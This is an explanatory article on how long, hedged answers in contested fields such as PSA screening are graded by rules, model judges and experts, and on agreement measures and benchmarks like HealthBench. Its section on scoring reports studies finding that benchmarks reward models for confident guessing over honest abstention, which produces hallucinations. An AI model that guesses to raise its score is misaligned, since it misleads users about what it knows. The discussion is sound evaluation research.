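# Limits of automated grading for long, hedged answers in contested domains

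## How long answers are graded and how graders are checked

A benchmark for an AI system consists of a set of questions or tasks and a way of scoring the results. Most AI systems return free text, so comparing two systems, or tracking one over time, requires a grader that turns thousands of texts into numbers. Grading is easy for a sum or a computer program that can be run against tests, but grading a page of hedged medical advice takes judgement, and any mistakes in that judgement end up in the benchmark's score.

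In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, the AI company sorts graders into three kinds: code, models and people.

### Rules, model judges and experts

Grading by code, or rule-based scoring, means applying a fixed procedure. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, used two of the simplest procedures on trivia questions. Both compare the response with a reference answer that the benchmark's makers supply in advance. "Exact match" accepts a response only if it is identical to a reference answer, while "contains" accepts any response that includes one. Multiple-choice scoring and tests of computer code are also rule-based. Rules cost little to run and give the same result every time. In its developer documentation, Anthropic calls code the fastest and most reliable way to grade, and advises using many automatically graded questions rather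 than a few graded by hand. However, a rule rejects a correct answer if the rule's author didn't foresee its wording.

A model judge, also called an LLM-as-judge or autograder, is a language model that grades another model's answer. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical judge prompt as containing an instruction, a scale that explains each possible score, the question, and the response. The instruction and scale stay the same across a benchmark, while the question and response change with every item. The prompt may also include a reference answer for comparison or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often with points.

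The form of a judge's output depends on the grading design. Thakur and colleagues had their judges answer with one word, "correct" or "incorrect". Other judges return a number from 1 to 5, or a verdict on each criterion, sometimes with reasons. These are all forms of pointwise grading, which scores one answer on its own. In pairwise grading, the judge receives two answers and picks the better one, which can still be bad. Dev and colleagues point out that pairwise grading is little use when there is only one answer, or when one needs to know how good an answer is.

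Human experts' grades are the usual standard for checking the other two kinds of grader, but experts are slow and expensive, and Dev and colleagues warn that people make grading errors too. For one test of 48 biology questions with long answers, the researchers had three biologists with doctorates grade every answer and treated the average grade as the truth, which is common practice.

### One question about PSA screening

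Should a 55-year-old man at average risk have a PSA test to screen for prostate cancer? The test measures prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood. A high level can indicate cancer, though usually it doesn't.

In November 2026 the American Cancer Society (2026) began recommending a prostate cancer screening test every two years for average-risk men from 50 to 69, provided that clinicians first explain the benefits and harms. It had previously left the decision to men and their doctors. A day later, Otis Brawley and Ian Schonman of Johns Hopkins University responded in The Cancer Letter's *ACS strengthens recommendation for prostate cancer screening* (2026), subtitled "Many will hear the endorsement and ignore the limitations". The UK National Screening Committee's *Minutes published of UK NSC March 2026 meeting* (2026) record that members recommended against screening the whole population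 because they expected it to do more harm than good. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel, takes an intermediate position. Its *Prostate Cancer* (2018), which the panel is now updating, made screening at 55 to 69 an individual decision.

These bodies are mostly looking at the same trials. The UK National Screening Committee's *Prostate Cancer Screening Economic Model* (2026) includes the 23-year results of a large European trial, which found about one prostate cancer death prevented for every 456 men invited and about 30% more diagnoses, roughly half of which were probably cancers that would never have caused harm. The American Cancer Society puts more weight on newer methods that spare men unnecessary biopsies and treatment. How much those methods help is uncertain. Mieke van Hemelrijck, an epidemiologist, comments in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to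 a systematic review and meta-analysis* that much of the trial evidence predates the wide use of MRI scans to decide who needs a biopsy. Even perfect data wouldn't settle how many cases of incontinence outweigh one death. The screening question is therefore contested, in the sense that competent specialists disagree and have no accepted procedure for settling it.

Here is an invented answer of the sort a good model might give:

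> Testing is a reasonable choice for him, though not an obvious one. Regular PSA tests probably lower his chance of dying of prostate cancer, but only slightly. Over 23 years, a large European trial found about one fewer death from the disease for every 456 men invited to test. The tests also find slow-growing cancers that would never have troubled him, and treating those can leave a man incontinent or impotent. An MRI scan before any biopsy may reduce that risk, but most of the big trials took place too early to show whether it does. He should test every two years if the small benefit matters more to him than those harms, and can reasonably decline otherwise.

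If the benchmark's author followed the American Cancer Society and entered "yes" as the reference answer, a keyword rule requiring an exact match would fail the response because it is a paragraph. If the rule instead checked whether the response contains "every two years", the response would pass, but so would "he should never test every two years". References also go out of date. The 2018 USPSTF statement gives about 1.3 deaths prevented per 1,000 men over 13 years, while the newer trial figure works out at about 2.2 per 1,000 over a longer period. A rule with the old number in it would mark the newer one wrong.

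A rubric gives the judge more guidance. One for this answer might have 20 points: 5 for the size of the benefit, 5 for the harmless cancers that screening finds, 3 for the side effects of treatment, 4 for tying the choice to the man's own priorities, and 3 for recommending a test every two years. The answer clearly earns the first 17. The last 3 depend on whether a conditional recommendation counts, which the rubric's author may never have considered. Not everyone would accept that last criterion, either. A British author might have given the 3 points for advising against screening.

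A holistic judge has no such list, only an instruction to rate the answer's overall quality from 1 to 5. It might give the answer a 5 for being balanced and accurate or a 3 for never taking a position, and both scores reflect defensible readings of "quality". Experiments are needed to show whether model judges consistently reward or penalize long or hedged answers. If the judge instead compared the answer with a blunt "yes, every two years until he is 69", the result would depend on the same choice between readings.

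Finally, two physicians asked to pass or fail the answer can disagree even if both read it correctly. One agrees with the new American guideline and fails the answer because it seems to make declining look as sensible as testing. The other passes it, thinking the decision belongs to the patient.

### Length, hedging, expertise and dispute

The PSA answer is hard to grade for several reasons, which people who argue about automated grading often conflate. It is long, so there are more claims to check. It is hedged, meaning that it qualifies its claims with uncertainty, conditions or opposing considerations, and the grader must judge whether each qualification is justified. Checking the figure of 456 takes specialist knowledge, and specialists disagree with one another.

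Length, hedging, specialist knowledge and dispute can each occur without the others. A full page on how to prepare for a blood test is long, but any careful reader with a checklist could grade it. "A raised PSA might mean cancer but probably doesn't" is hedged but correct, since about 72% of people with a raised level turn out not to have the disease, according to the UK committee's document. It takes specialist knowledge to say what level the American Cancer Society treats as elevated in a man of 55, but the answer is a single number, 3.0 nanograms per millilitre, which a rule can check. A bare yes or no on whether he should be screened is short and unhedged, but still disputed.

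There is some evidence that missing or unclear information in a question divides experts more than the length of the answer or uncertainty in the medicine itself. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 grades that 186 physicians gave in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. Each physician decided whether an answer met a particular criterion, and they split on 22.5% of cases. Longer answers did not produce significantly more disagreement once the analysis allowed for the fact that many cases shared the same criterion. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the question had missing or unclear information, 13.4% where the question was clear but the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty.

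That last number is easy to overinterpret. Medical uncertainty is different from a contested question, because physicians can be unsure about the medicine and still agree that a good answer should admit it. Missing information had a real effect, but it explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation remains unexplained, and because 94% of the cases had just two graders, a split usually means that one physician disagreed with one other.

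Still, the result fits the PSA question. The question includes the words "at average risk" because the American Cancer Society has different schedules for Black men and for men with a strong family history. Without those words, two physicians could disagree simply because they pictured different patients. Anthropic's guide suggests checking whether two experts working independently would reach the same verdict on a task, and refining the task if they wouldn't. This is good advice when a task is missing information, but it doesn't help when experts have a real dispute. The physicians would agree if the question were changed to "What does the American Cancer Society recommend?", but they would be grading answers to a different and much easier question.

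### Measures of agreement

Researchers usually check a grader by comparing its grades with an expert's on the same answers. They also compare two experts' grades to measure how closely experts agree with each other. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers on which both graders give the same grade.

Raw agreement between a model judge and an expert can mislead badly. Suppose the expert passes 90 of 100 answers about PSA screening and fails 10, while the judge passes all 100. Their raw agreement is 90%, the same as if the judge had passed every answer without reading it, and the judge has caught none of the bad answers.

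Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both graders assigned passes and fails at random, each at their usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. In the example, pₑ is 0.9 × 1.0 for passes plus 0.1 × 0 for fails, or 0.9. Kappa is therefore (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9), which is 0.

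In a real but less extreme case, Borgohain and Mariathas had three models sort rubric criteria into types and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two graders. Raw agreement was 0.80 and chance agreement 0.65, so kappa was 0.15 / 0.35, or about 0.43. Thakur and colleagues began with Cohen's kappa and later switched to Scott's pi, a similar measure that estimates chance agreement from both graders' pooled grades. Using 2024 models, they found that some judges agreed with people on more than 90% of answers but still gave overall scores more than 10 points away from the human scores.

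Macro F1 deals with the same problem by counting the rare grade as much as the common one. The score for each grade is twice the number of answers that both graders gave it, divided by the total number of times the two graders used it. In the example this is 180/190, or 0.95, for passes and 0/10, or 0, for fails. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two scores, 0.47. On HealthBench, the model GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 when its grades were compared with the physicians' grades.

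The table compares the rubber stamp with a second invented judge, which fails 10 answers and gets 5 of the expert's 10 right.

| Measure | Judge that passes everything | Judge that finds 5 of the 10 bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.44 |
| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Correlation | undefined | 0.44 |
| Mean absolute error (pass = 1, fail = 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
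| Pass rate (the expert's is 90%) | 100% | 90% |

The two remaining measures are mostly for grades on a scale. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether one grader's marks rise and fall with the other's. Spearman's version uses only the rank order. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's mark and the expert's, ignoring direction. Dev and colleagues normalised it to compare tests with different scales. A judge that always marks one point below the expert has a perfect correlation and a mean absolute error of 1. Which measure matters depends on the purpose. In the experiment by Thakur and colleagues, the crude "contains" rule was mediocre on individual answers, with a Scott's pi of 0.64, but it ranked nine models almost exactly as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99. That is good enough for choosing the best model, but not for deciding whether a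 given piece of medical advice is safe.

All of these measures treat the expert's grade as the truth, which is a problem when experts disagree. If one physician gives the PSA answer a 5 and the other gives it a 1, the average is 3, and a judge that returns a 3 has zero error even though it matches neither physician. Pass/fail grades have an agreement ceiling, the highest score a judge can be expected to reach against noisy human grades, because no judge can match both physicians when they split. If every HealthBench case had exactly two graders, a 22.5% split rate would limit even an ideal judge to matching about 89% of the individual grades.

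People who work on evaluation draw very different conclusions from this. Some would score only what a rule can check and accept that many important questions will go untested. Others think model judges already agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other, and that asking for more makes no sense. Sceptics reply that a judge can't be trusted to grade an answer to a question it couldn't have answered itself. Some also object to using expert agreement as the test, since experts can agree and be wrong, or reasonably disagree. A further group would grade only the argument and not its conclusion. The two physicians would then check whether the PSA answer's figures are right and whether its advice follows from them, and they might well give it the same mark.

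## The case for scoring only what a rule can check

Rules are cheap to run, consistent and open to inspection. Anyone who doubts a mark can read the rule, rerun it and find the cases it gets wrong. Model judges are harder to audit because a developer can replace one with another that scores answers differently, and even when the judge stays the same, it is hard to establish why it scored one answer above another.

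There is a further argument for rules on contested questions. If specialists can't agree on whether a 55-year-old man should have a PSA test, a benchmark that marks "yes" as correct measures agreement with whoever wrote the answer key. On this view, it is better to ask only questions with checkable answers, such as what the European trial found, and to publish no score for the rest. But a rule can only score answers that fit it, and hedged answers often don't.

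### Four rules and a hedged answer

Suppose the reference answer to the PSA question is "He should have a PSA test every two years", and a model replies, "Probably yes, unless he would rather avoid treatment for a harmless cancer."

Exact match marks this reply wrong. A "contains" rule marks it correct if the benchmark lists "yes" as an alias, an accepted alternative to the reference answer's wording. But the rule also accepts "Yes, unless he is over 50", which means no here because the man is over 50.

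Word-overlap metrics give partial credit for the words, or short runs of words, that a response shares with the reference. The best known are BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation. A simple version doubles the number of shared words and divides by the total number of words in the two texts. "He should never have a PSA test every two years" contains all nine words of the reference plus one more, so it scores 18/19, or 0.95. The hedged reply shares only "he" and "a" and scores 4/21, or 0.19. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* likewise concludes that BLEU and ROUGE fail to capture factual consistency.

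Refusal-phrase matching checks whether a model declined to answer. It counts any response that contains a stock phrase, such as "I can't" or "I'm sorry", as a refusal. It would therefore wrongly count "I can't give medical advice, but he should have a PSA test every two years" as a refusal, even though the response answers the question. In a safety test, where the request is for something dangerous, the same mistake is a false negative, because a harmful answer is counted as a refusal. The rule also misses refusals worded without a stock phrase, such as "Only his own doctor could tell him that."

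Multiple choice avoids most of these problems by fixing the format, so the rule only has to compare the chosen letter with the key. But if the model writes "Probably A, unless he wants to avoid side effects", the rule either extracts the A and scores the answer the same as "Certainly A", or finds no lone letter and gives it zero.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) measured how often such rules fail on short factual questions, where they ought to do best. The rule-based grader looked for aliases of the right answer and for abstention phrases in the first sentence. It matched hand-checked labels on 83.8% of 240 randomly chosen replies, while a model judge matched them on 97.1%.

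The errors were also uneven across model families. Three of the four families Moon studied almost never announced an abstention in the first sentence, so the rule recorded almost none for them. Uneven errors are worse than random ones, which tend to average out in comparisons between models. The crude "contains" rule that Thakur and colleagues tested still ranked models well, but a rule that misclassifies one family's abstentions can get both the scores and the ranking wrong.

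### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models state falsehoods confidently partly because most benchmarks reward guessing. This criticism applies even if the grader never misreads an answer.

If a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever *p* is above zero. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that this argument is strongest for multiple choice, where a model with no relevant knowledge still gains by picking at random. With four options, random picks earn an average of a quarter of a point per question.

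Now let a wrong answer cost *L* points. The expected score of a guess becomes

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Abstaining still scores 0.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess only if confidence exceeds | Expected score of a guess at 25% confidence | At 60% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
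| 3 | 75% | −2.00 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.50 | −3.00 | −1.00 |

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model is two points ahead on accuracy alone, but with a penalty of one point per wrong answer, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4. Any penalty above about 0.04 points reverses the order. With a one-point penalty, though, a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would score 0 and beat them both, so a penalty can also put a useless model first.

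Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses model judges with a rubric, and the rubric's wording suggests that an honest "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts. So the problem lies in the scoring scheme, and replacing the rule with a judge doesn't remove it. Someone who wants only rules can accept this criticism and add a penalty for wrong answers, which is also a rule.

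### Do stated penalties work?

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, as some human exams do, so that a model can decide whether to guess. They tested this for the *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Four leading models of the time abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but they were still overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

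The same experiment shows how scoring could affect what developers build. The researchers tried to reduce errors by having a model answer twice and abstain if its answers conflicted. For Gemini 3 Pro, this method cut ordinary accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, but raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55 when the question stated a penalty of 1. A developer watching only accuracy would have rejected a method that made the model more reliable.

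Moon's results are less encouraging. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models, stating the threshold as Kalai and colleagues suggest. Raising it from 50% to 90% should have made the models more cautious, but average abstention fell by 5.5 percentage points. Moon then added a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". At a threshold of 75%, this raised abstention from 20% to 91%, but changing the threshold within that format made almost no difference. The models responded far more to the instruction's wording than to the stakes. This is a problem for rule-based scoring in general, because a fixed reply format is the obvious way to make answers easy to check by rule, and here the format changed the behaviour Moon was trying to measure.

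Other experiments had similar results. Moon reports that *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that changing the stated penalty hardly affected how often models abstained, although applying a threshold afterwards to their stated confidence improved their scores. *I-CALM* (2026) found that models responded much more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. Moon's models had at most 32 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems. They do mean that a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model is weighing its chance of being right.

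Another objection is commercial. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations but argues that they would spoil the experience of using a chatbot. That may be true of a product, but it is a weak reason to keep a benchmark that doesn't distinguish an honest abstention from an error. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely say how confident an answer must be, so a test with a stated threshold is less like ordinary use.

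The bigger difficulty for long, hedged answers is that the scheme has only three categories: correct, incorrect and abstain. Kalai and colleagues say it would be desirable to handle phrases such as "I would guess", but their scoring doesn't do so. Their framework can cover long answers by counting any answer that contains a falsehood as an error, though they suggest that degrees of error would be more natural. Suppose a model has 95% confidence in each claim it makes, and the claims are independent. Its confidence that the whole answer is right is then 86% for an answer with three claims and 60% for one with ten. If the threshold is 75%, the model should give the short answer and withhold the long one, even though it has the same confidence in each claim.

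Penalties don't help with a contested question either. If the correct answer in the key is that the man should be screened, *p* is the probability that the key contains that answer. A model that picks the guideline the benchmark's author prefers will outscore one that describes the disagreement.

### Rules for contested subjects

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes two benchmarks designed to keep mechanical scoring in subjects where experts disagree. The researchers work at Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

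DTBench covers decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and concentrates on variants of Newcomb's problem. In the standard version, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box holding $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence of what the predictor did. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the closed box has an expected value of $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both. Causal decision theory holds that the money is already in place, so taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 better off whatever the predictor did. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right.

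A question can therefore avoid the dispute by asking what evidential decision theory recommends rather than which choice is rational. DTBench separates questions in a similar way. It has 407 multiple-choice questions that its makers consider to have objectively correct answers. Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote most of them, and Cooper independently checked them all. Another 130 questions ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box or two. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, these don't count towards the score because they have no objectively correct answers. Epoch AI still records how often a model's attitudes match evidential decision theory. Reporting a model's position without grading it seems a sensible way to treat a disputed question.

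By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had answered 98% of the 407 questions correctly, compared with 40% expected from random guessing. This is good evidence that the model can work out what follows in a well-specified decision problem, but not that it can set up such a problem from a messy description, notice that a standard argument depends on a doubtful assumption, or write a page on Newcomb's problem that a specialist would find fair. Multiple choice doesn't test any of these skills, because each question already frames the problem and lists the possible answers. Scores on the test also have almost no room left to improve, though the wider skill isn't necessarily close to its limit. The best score on an index combining DTBench with ACCoRD and a test of judging arguments was 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91.

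ACCoRD asks a model for probabilities or preferences and checks whether the replies are consistent, which requires no answer key. For example, it might ask one copy of the model for the probability of a claim A, and another copy for the probability that A and B are both true. A is true whenever A and B are both true, so P(A) must be at least P(A and B). If a model gives a 60% chance that fish feel pain, and a 70% chance that fish feel pain and suffer as intensely as mammals, at least one number is wrong. A rule can detect this even though nobody knows the right numbers.

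Scoring by rule moves the human judgement in the benchmark from marking answers to writing questions, which took expert work. Models generated nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, and an automated pipeline checked them. The researchers then checked and approved 567 by hand, and only those count towards the index. This care was needed because a sensible model could break the rule if the second question subtly changed the meaning of A.

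Cooper and colleagues treat a model's inconsistency on a set of questions as a good sign that one shouldn't trust its reasoning about them by default, but consistency doesn't show that the reasoning is trustworthy. A model passes the test if it puts the chance of fish pain at 1% and the chance that both claims are true at 0.5%, or if it answers 95% and 90%. This neutrality is useful if the question is contested, but the same rule would pass a model that put the chance that the Earth is flat at 95% and the chance that the Earth and the Moon are both flat at 90%. A model could also pass by answering 50% to both questions every time, without any reasoning about fish.

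ACCoRD also accepts only numbers and preference orderings. When GPT-4 took the test, it declined to answer 18% of the items fully, which left its score incomplete. A model that replied "about 60%, unless pain requires a cortex" would have to drop the condition, which is the part a specialist would most want to examine.

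## The case that model judges already match experts

A specialist can grade an answer such as "about 60%, unless pain requires a cortex" without ignoring the condition, but a second specialist may give it a different grade. Some researchers therefore think a realistic target is for model judges to agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. A judge that reaches this target can replace one of the experts without making the grades less consistent. Borgohain and Mariathas apply this reasoning to GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709 on HealthBench. They attribute the shortfall from a perfect score mostly to disagreement among the physicians, not to a weakness in the model.

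Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the idea into a statistical test for projects in which the same people grade every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends it to larger projects, where different people grade different items. It draws a random sample of answers that each have several human grades and measures how well those grades agree. It then replaces one human grade per answer with the judge's and measures agreement again. The judge passes if, over many draws, the panels that include it agree statistically no worse than the all-human ones. About 100 answers are often enough.

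*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used a less demanding standard. Three senior physicians each checked 159 answers against rubrics, and the study treated their majority verdict as correct. The judge was acceptable if its macro F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' own scores, or if the 95% confidence interval around its macro F1 contained the physicians' average. The second condition is weak because a smaller sample widens the interval and makes the condition easier to meet, whereas a judge with too little data fails AltRA-Test.

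### HealthBench

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in May 2025, provides much of the evidence for this view. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, which documents a public version of the test, describes 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric, and credits 262 physicians from 60 countries.

In its worked example, a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes is about to start insulin and fears needles and low blood sugar. An answer earns 5 points for explaining why she needs insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for telling her to consult a clinician about the dose. It loses 8 for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. The score is the total divided by the 22 positive points available, so an answer whose only fault is inventing clinical information gets 14/22, or 0.64. The judge sees the conversation and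 one criterion at a time and decides only whether the answer meets that criterion. A single conversation can take 10 to 20 of these decisions.

The conversations fall into seven themes. The one closest to the PSA question is "responding under uncertainty", with 1,071 conversations. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), this theme tests whether a model expresses uncertainty appropriately when the situation is ambiguous or the evidence is weak.

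To test whether a model could do the grading, OpenAI compared model verdicts with the physicians' on 34 criteria that many conversations share. In this "meta-evaluation", which covers 29,511 pairings of an answer with a criterion, GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709. A judge that passed everything would score about 0.44, since physicians passed 77% of the cases. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI search summaries, reran the comparison on 3,000 of the cases and got 0.707.

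Borgohain and Mariathas report that macro F1 between physicians ranges from 0.57 to 0.73 across the themes. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) gives almost the same range between the model and physicians, 0.572 to 0.706. Physicians disagreed least about responding under uncertainty (19.2% of cases) and most about asking for missing context (30.0%).

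Smaller models can also meet the replacement standard. *MeditronFO* (2026), which presents a family of open medical models, tested Gemma-4-31B as a judge on the full meta-evaluation. Gemma's macro F1 was 0.698, slightly above the 0.672 that physicians had when the researchers scored each one against the others who had graded the same case.

However, two judges can both agree well with physicians and still give the same model very different benchmark scores. *MeditronFO* compares its HealthBench scores for gpt-oss-120b with those OpenAI published for the same model at the same reasoning setting.

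| Judge | All conversations | Hard conversations | The 34 shared criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI's run) | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

Gemma is stricter than GPT-4.1 on the shared criteria and more lenient on those written for a single conversation, so no fixed correction would make their scores agree. The meta-evaluation couldn't have revealed this leniency because it covers only the shared criteria, which are a small part of the benchmark. Of the 41,180 criteria that *Does the Citation Matter?* applied, 85% were each written for a single conversation. HealthBench scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, even if each judge has passed the test against physicians.

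*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on conversation-specific criteria, using 79 HealthBench conversations adapted to Japanese medicine. Two physicians graded an answer to each conversation, and a group that included physicians then settled their disagreements. Nine judge set-ups, including current models such as Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.795 to 0.851 against the settled grades on balanced F1, a measure similar to macro F1. The two physicians scored 0.756 against each other.

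The judges' lead looks clearer than it is because they were compared with the settled grades, while the physicians were compared with each other. When two physicians disagree on a yes-or-no criterion, the settled grade has to match one of them, so on average a physician will match the settled grades more often than the other physician's. The two gave the same grade 75.6% of the time. If the group changed only the disputed grades, they matched the settled ones about 88% of the time on average. That figure favors the physicians, since their own grades helped to determine the settled ones. The judges are probably close to a physician's level here, but the data don't show that they exceed it.

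### What the rubric leaves to the judge

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) applied HealthBench's approach to law and finance. The benchmark has 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, and 182 professionals contributed to it. To choose a judge, the researchers collected answers to 101 tasks from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two experts and three model judges then marked whether each answer met each criterion. The table gives each model judge's average agreement with the two experts, and the experts' agreement with each other.

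| Grader | Cohen's kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini effectively tie with the human expert, scoring slightly higher on kappa and slightly lower on macro F1. The researchers chose o4-mini because it was cheaper. This is cleaner evidence that model judges match experts than the Japanese study, because judges and experts were both compared with the grades of one individual expert. The comparison covers roughly 3,500 decisions, based on PRBench's average of nearly 18 criteria per task. Half the answers came from GPT-5, an OpenAI model like the two best judges, and the researchers pooled the results, so we can't tell from the figures whether those judges graded its answers more leniently.

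The result depends heavily on how the experts wrote the rubrics. PRBench's rules require each criterion to test one thing, to include all the information needed to score an answer, and to be objective enough for most readers to agree on the verdict. One criterion penalises an answer for discussing Section 355 of the US tax code where it is irrelevant. Anyone can check whether the answer discusses that section, even though only a tax specialist would know that it is irrelevant.

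Many of HealthBench's criteria work the same way. For the PSA answer, a criterion might read "States that screening prevents about one prostate cancer death for every 456 men invited". A judge could apply this without having heard of the European trial. A criterion like "Describes the benefit accurately" would be much harder to apply, because the judge would have to know the right figure. HealthBench has some harder criteria like this, such as the 8-point penalty for inventing clinical information.

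Both benchmarks support the claim that a model can replace a second expert in checking an answer against a rubric experts have already written. People often draw a broader conclusion, but the benchmarks don't show whether the model could have written the rubric or whether the rubric is right. Hisada and colleagues describe a HealthBench conversation about chest pain that came from Brazil. After a plain translation into Japanese, one criterion still required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 answers met it. When the physicians changed the number to Japan's 119, 48 of the 54 did. A model judge and a physician who both applied the unadapted criterion would have agreed perfectly while failing good advice.

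*MeditronFO* shows how Gemma-4-31B, which narrowly outperformed physicians on HealthBench's shared criteria, can perform with less help. A clinician looked for faults in 60 items of medical training data, and Gemma looked for the same general kinds of fault, with no list of what each item should contain. Gemma found 3 of the 6 factual errors the clinician had found, and 1 of the 4 hallucinations. It did better as a coarse filter, flagging 8 of the 10 items the clinician had rejected, though it also flagged 11 of the 50 the clinician had accepted. The sample is small, and a second clinician might also have missed some of the errors.

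### Structured tasks and medical reasoning

Li and colleagues reviewed 49 healthcare studies that used model judges, nearly all from 2024 or later. Agreement was 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation tasks, 0.64 to 0.79 on semi-structured assessments, and 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. The studies measured agreement differently, so these ranges are only roughly comparable, but the decline is large.

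Supporters of model judges reply that agreement between experts is low on complex reasoning too. In MedHELM, a collection of medical tests, a jury of models agreed with clinicians at an intraclass correlation of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement, and clinicians agreed with each other at 0.43. Borgohain and Mariathas suspect that the jury scored slightly higher because it is more consistent, not because it judges better. Either way, the jury passes the replacement test. But a pass at this level means much less than one at 0.9, because a single grade from either the jury or a clinician poorly predicts the next clinician's grade.

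The review also found that many researchers assume that model judges match experts without checking. Thirteen of the 49 studies involved no human experts, and the other 36 used a median of three. Only 13 studies tested the judge for bias, and just one tested whether it favoured longer answers. HealthBench, with 262 physicians, and MedHELM, with 49 clinicians, used far more experts, but their results don't show that a different judge would match experts with a different prompt and task.

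### Research ideas

Research proposals are a harder test of this view because nobody can write a rubric listing what a good new idea must contain, so judges have to score general qualities such as novelty, soundness and impact. Two studies from late 2026 found that the best model judges still roughly matched experts, but both samples were small.

In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes machine-learning research proposals and used a model judge to score them. To check the judge, they had two experts score 50 proposals from nine systems. Averaged over seven dimensions, the two experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.56. The three best model judges correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the average of the experts' scores. The researchers concluded that model judges are a reasonable proxy for experts.

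As in the Japanese study, the judges had an easier target than the experts, because averaging two people's scores cancels some of their individual quirks. A third expert as good as the first two would probably correlate with that average at about 0.63. The sample is also too small to tell these correlations apart. On a single dimension, a correlation of 0.56 from 50 proposals has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.33 to 0.73.

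Model judges can favour text from their own model family, a bias called self-preference. This is a concern here because the main judge, Qwen3.6-27B, was also the model underlying the trained version of IdeaScientist. The researchers measured how much higher each judge scored its own family's text than the other judges did. The gap was negligible for Qwen, and smaller than for Claude Opus 4.8. This is reassuring, but the method can't detect a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for a style that models write and experts don't value.

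In *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three experts score 72 ideas, one from each of six systems in each of 12 research areas, without knowing which system produced each one. Averaged over six dimensions, the experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59. For any single dimension, 72 ideas give an interval of about 0.39 to 0.71 around the experts' 0.57, so the model again at best tied with the experts.

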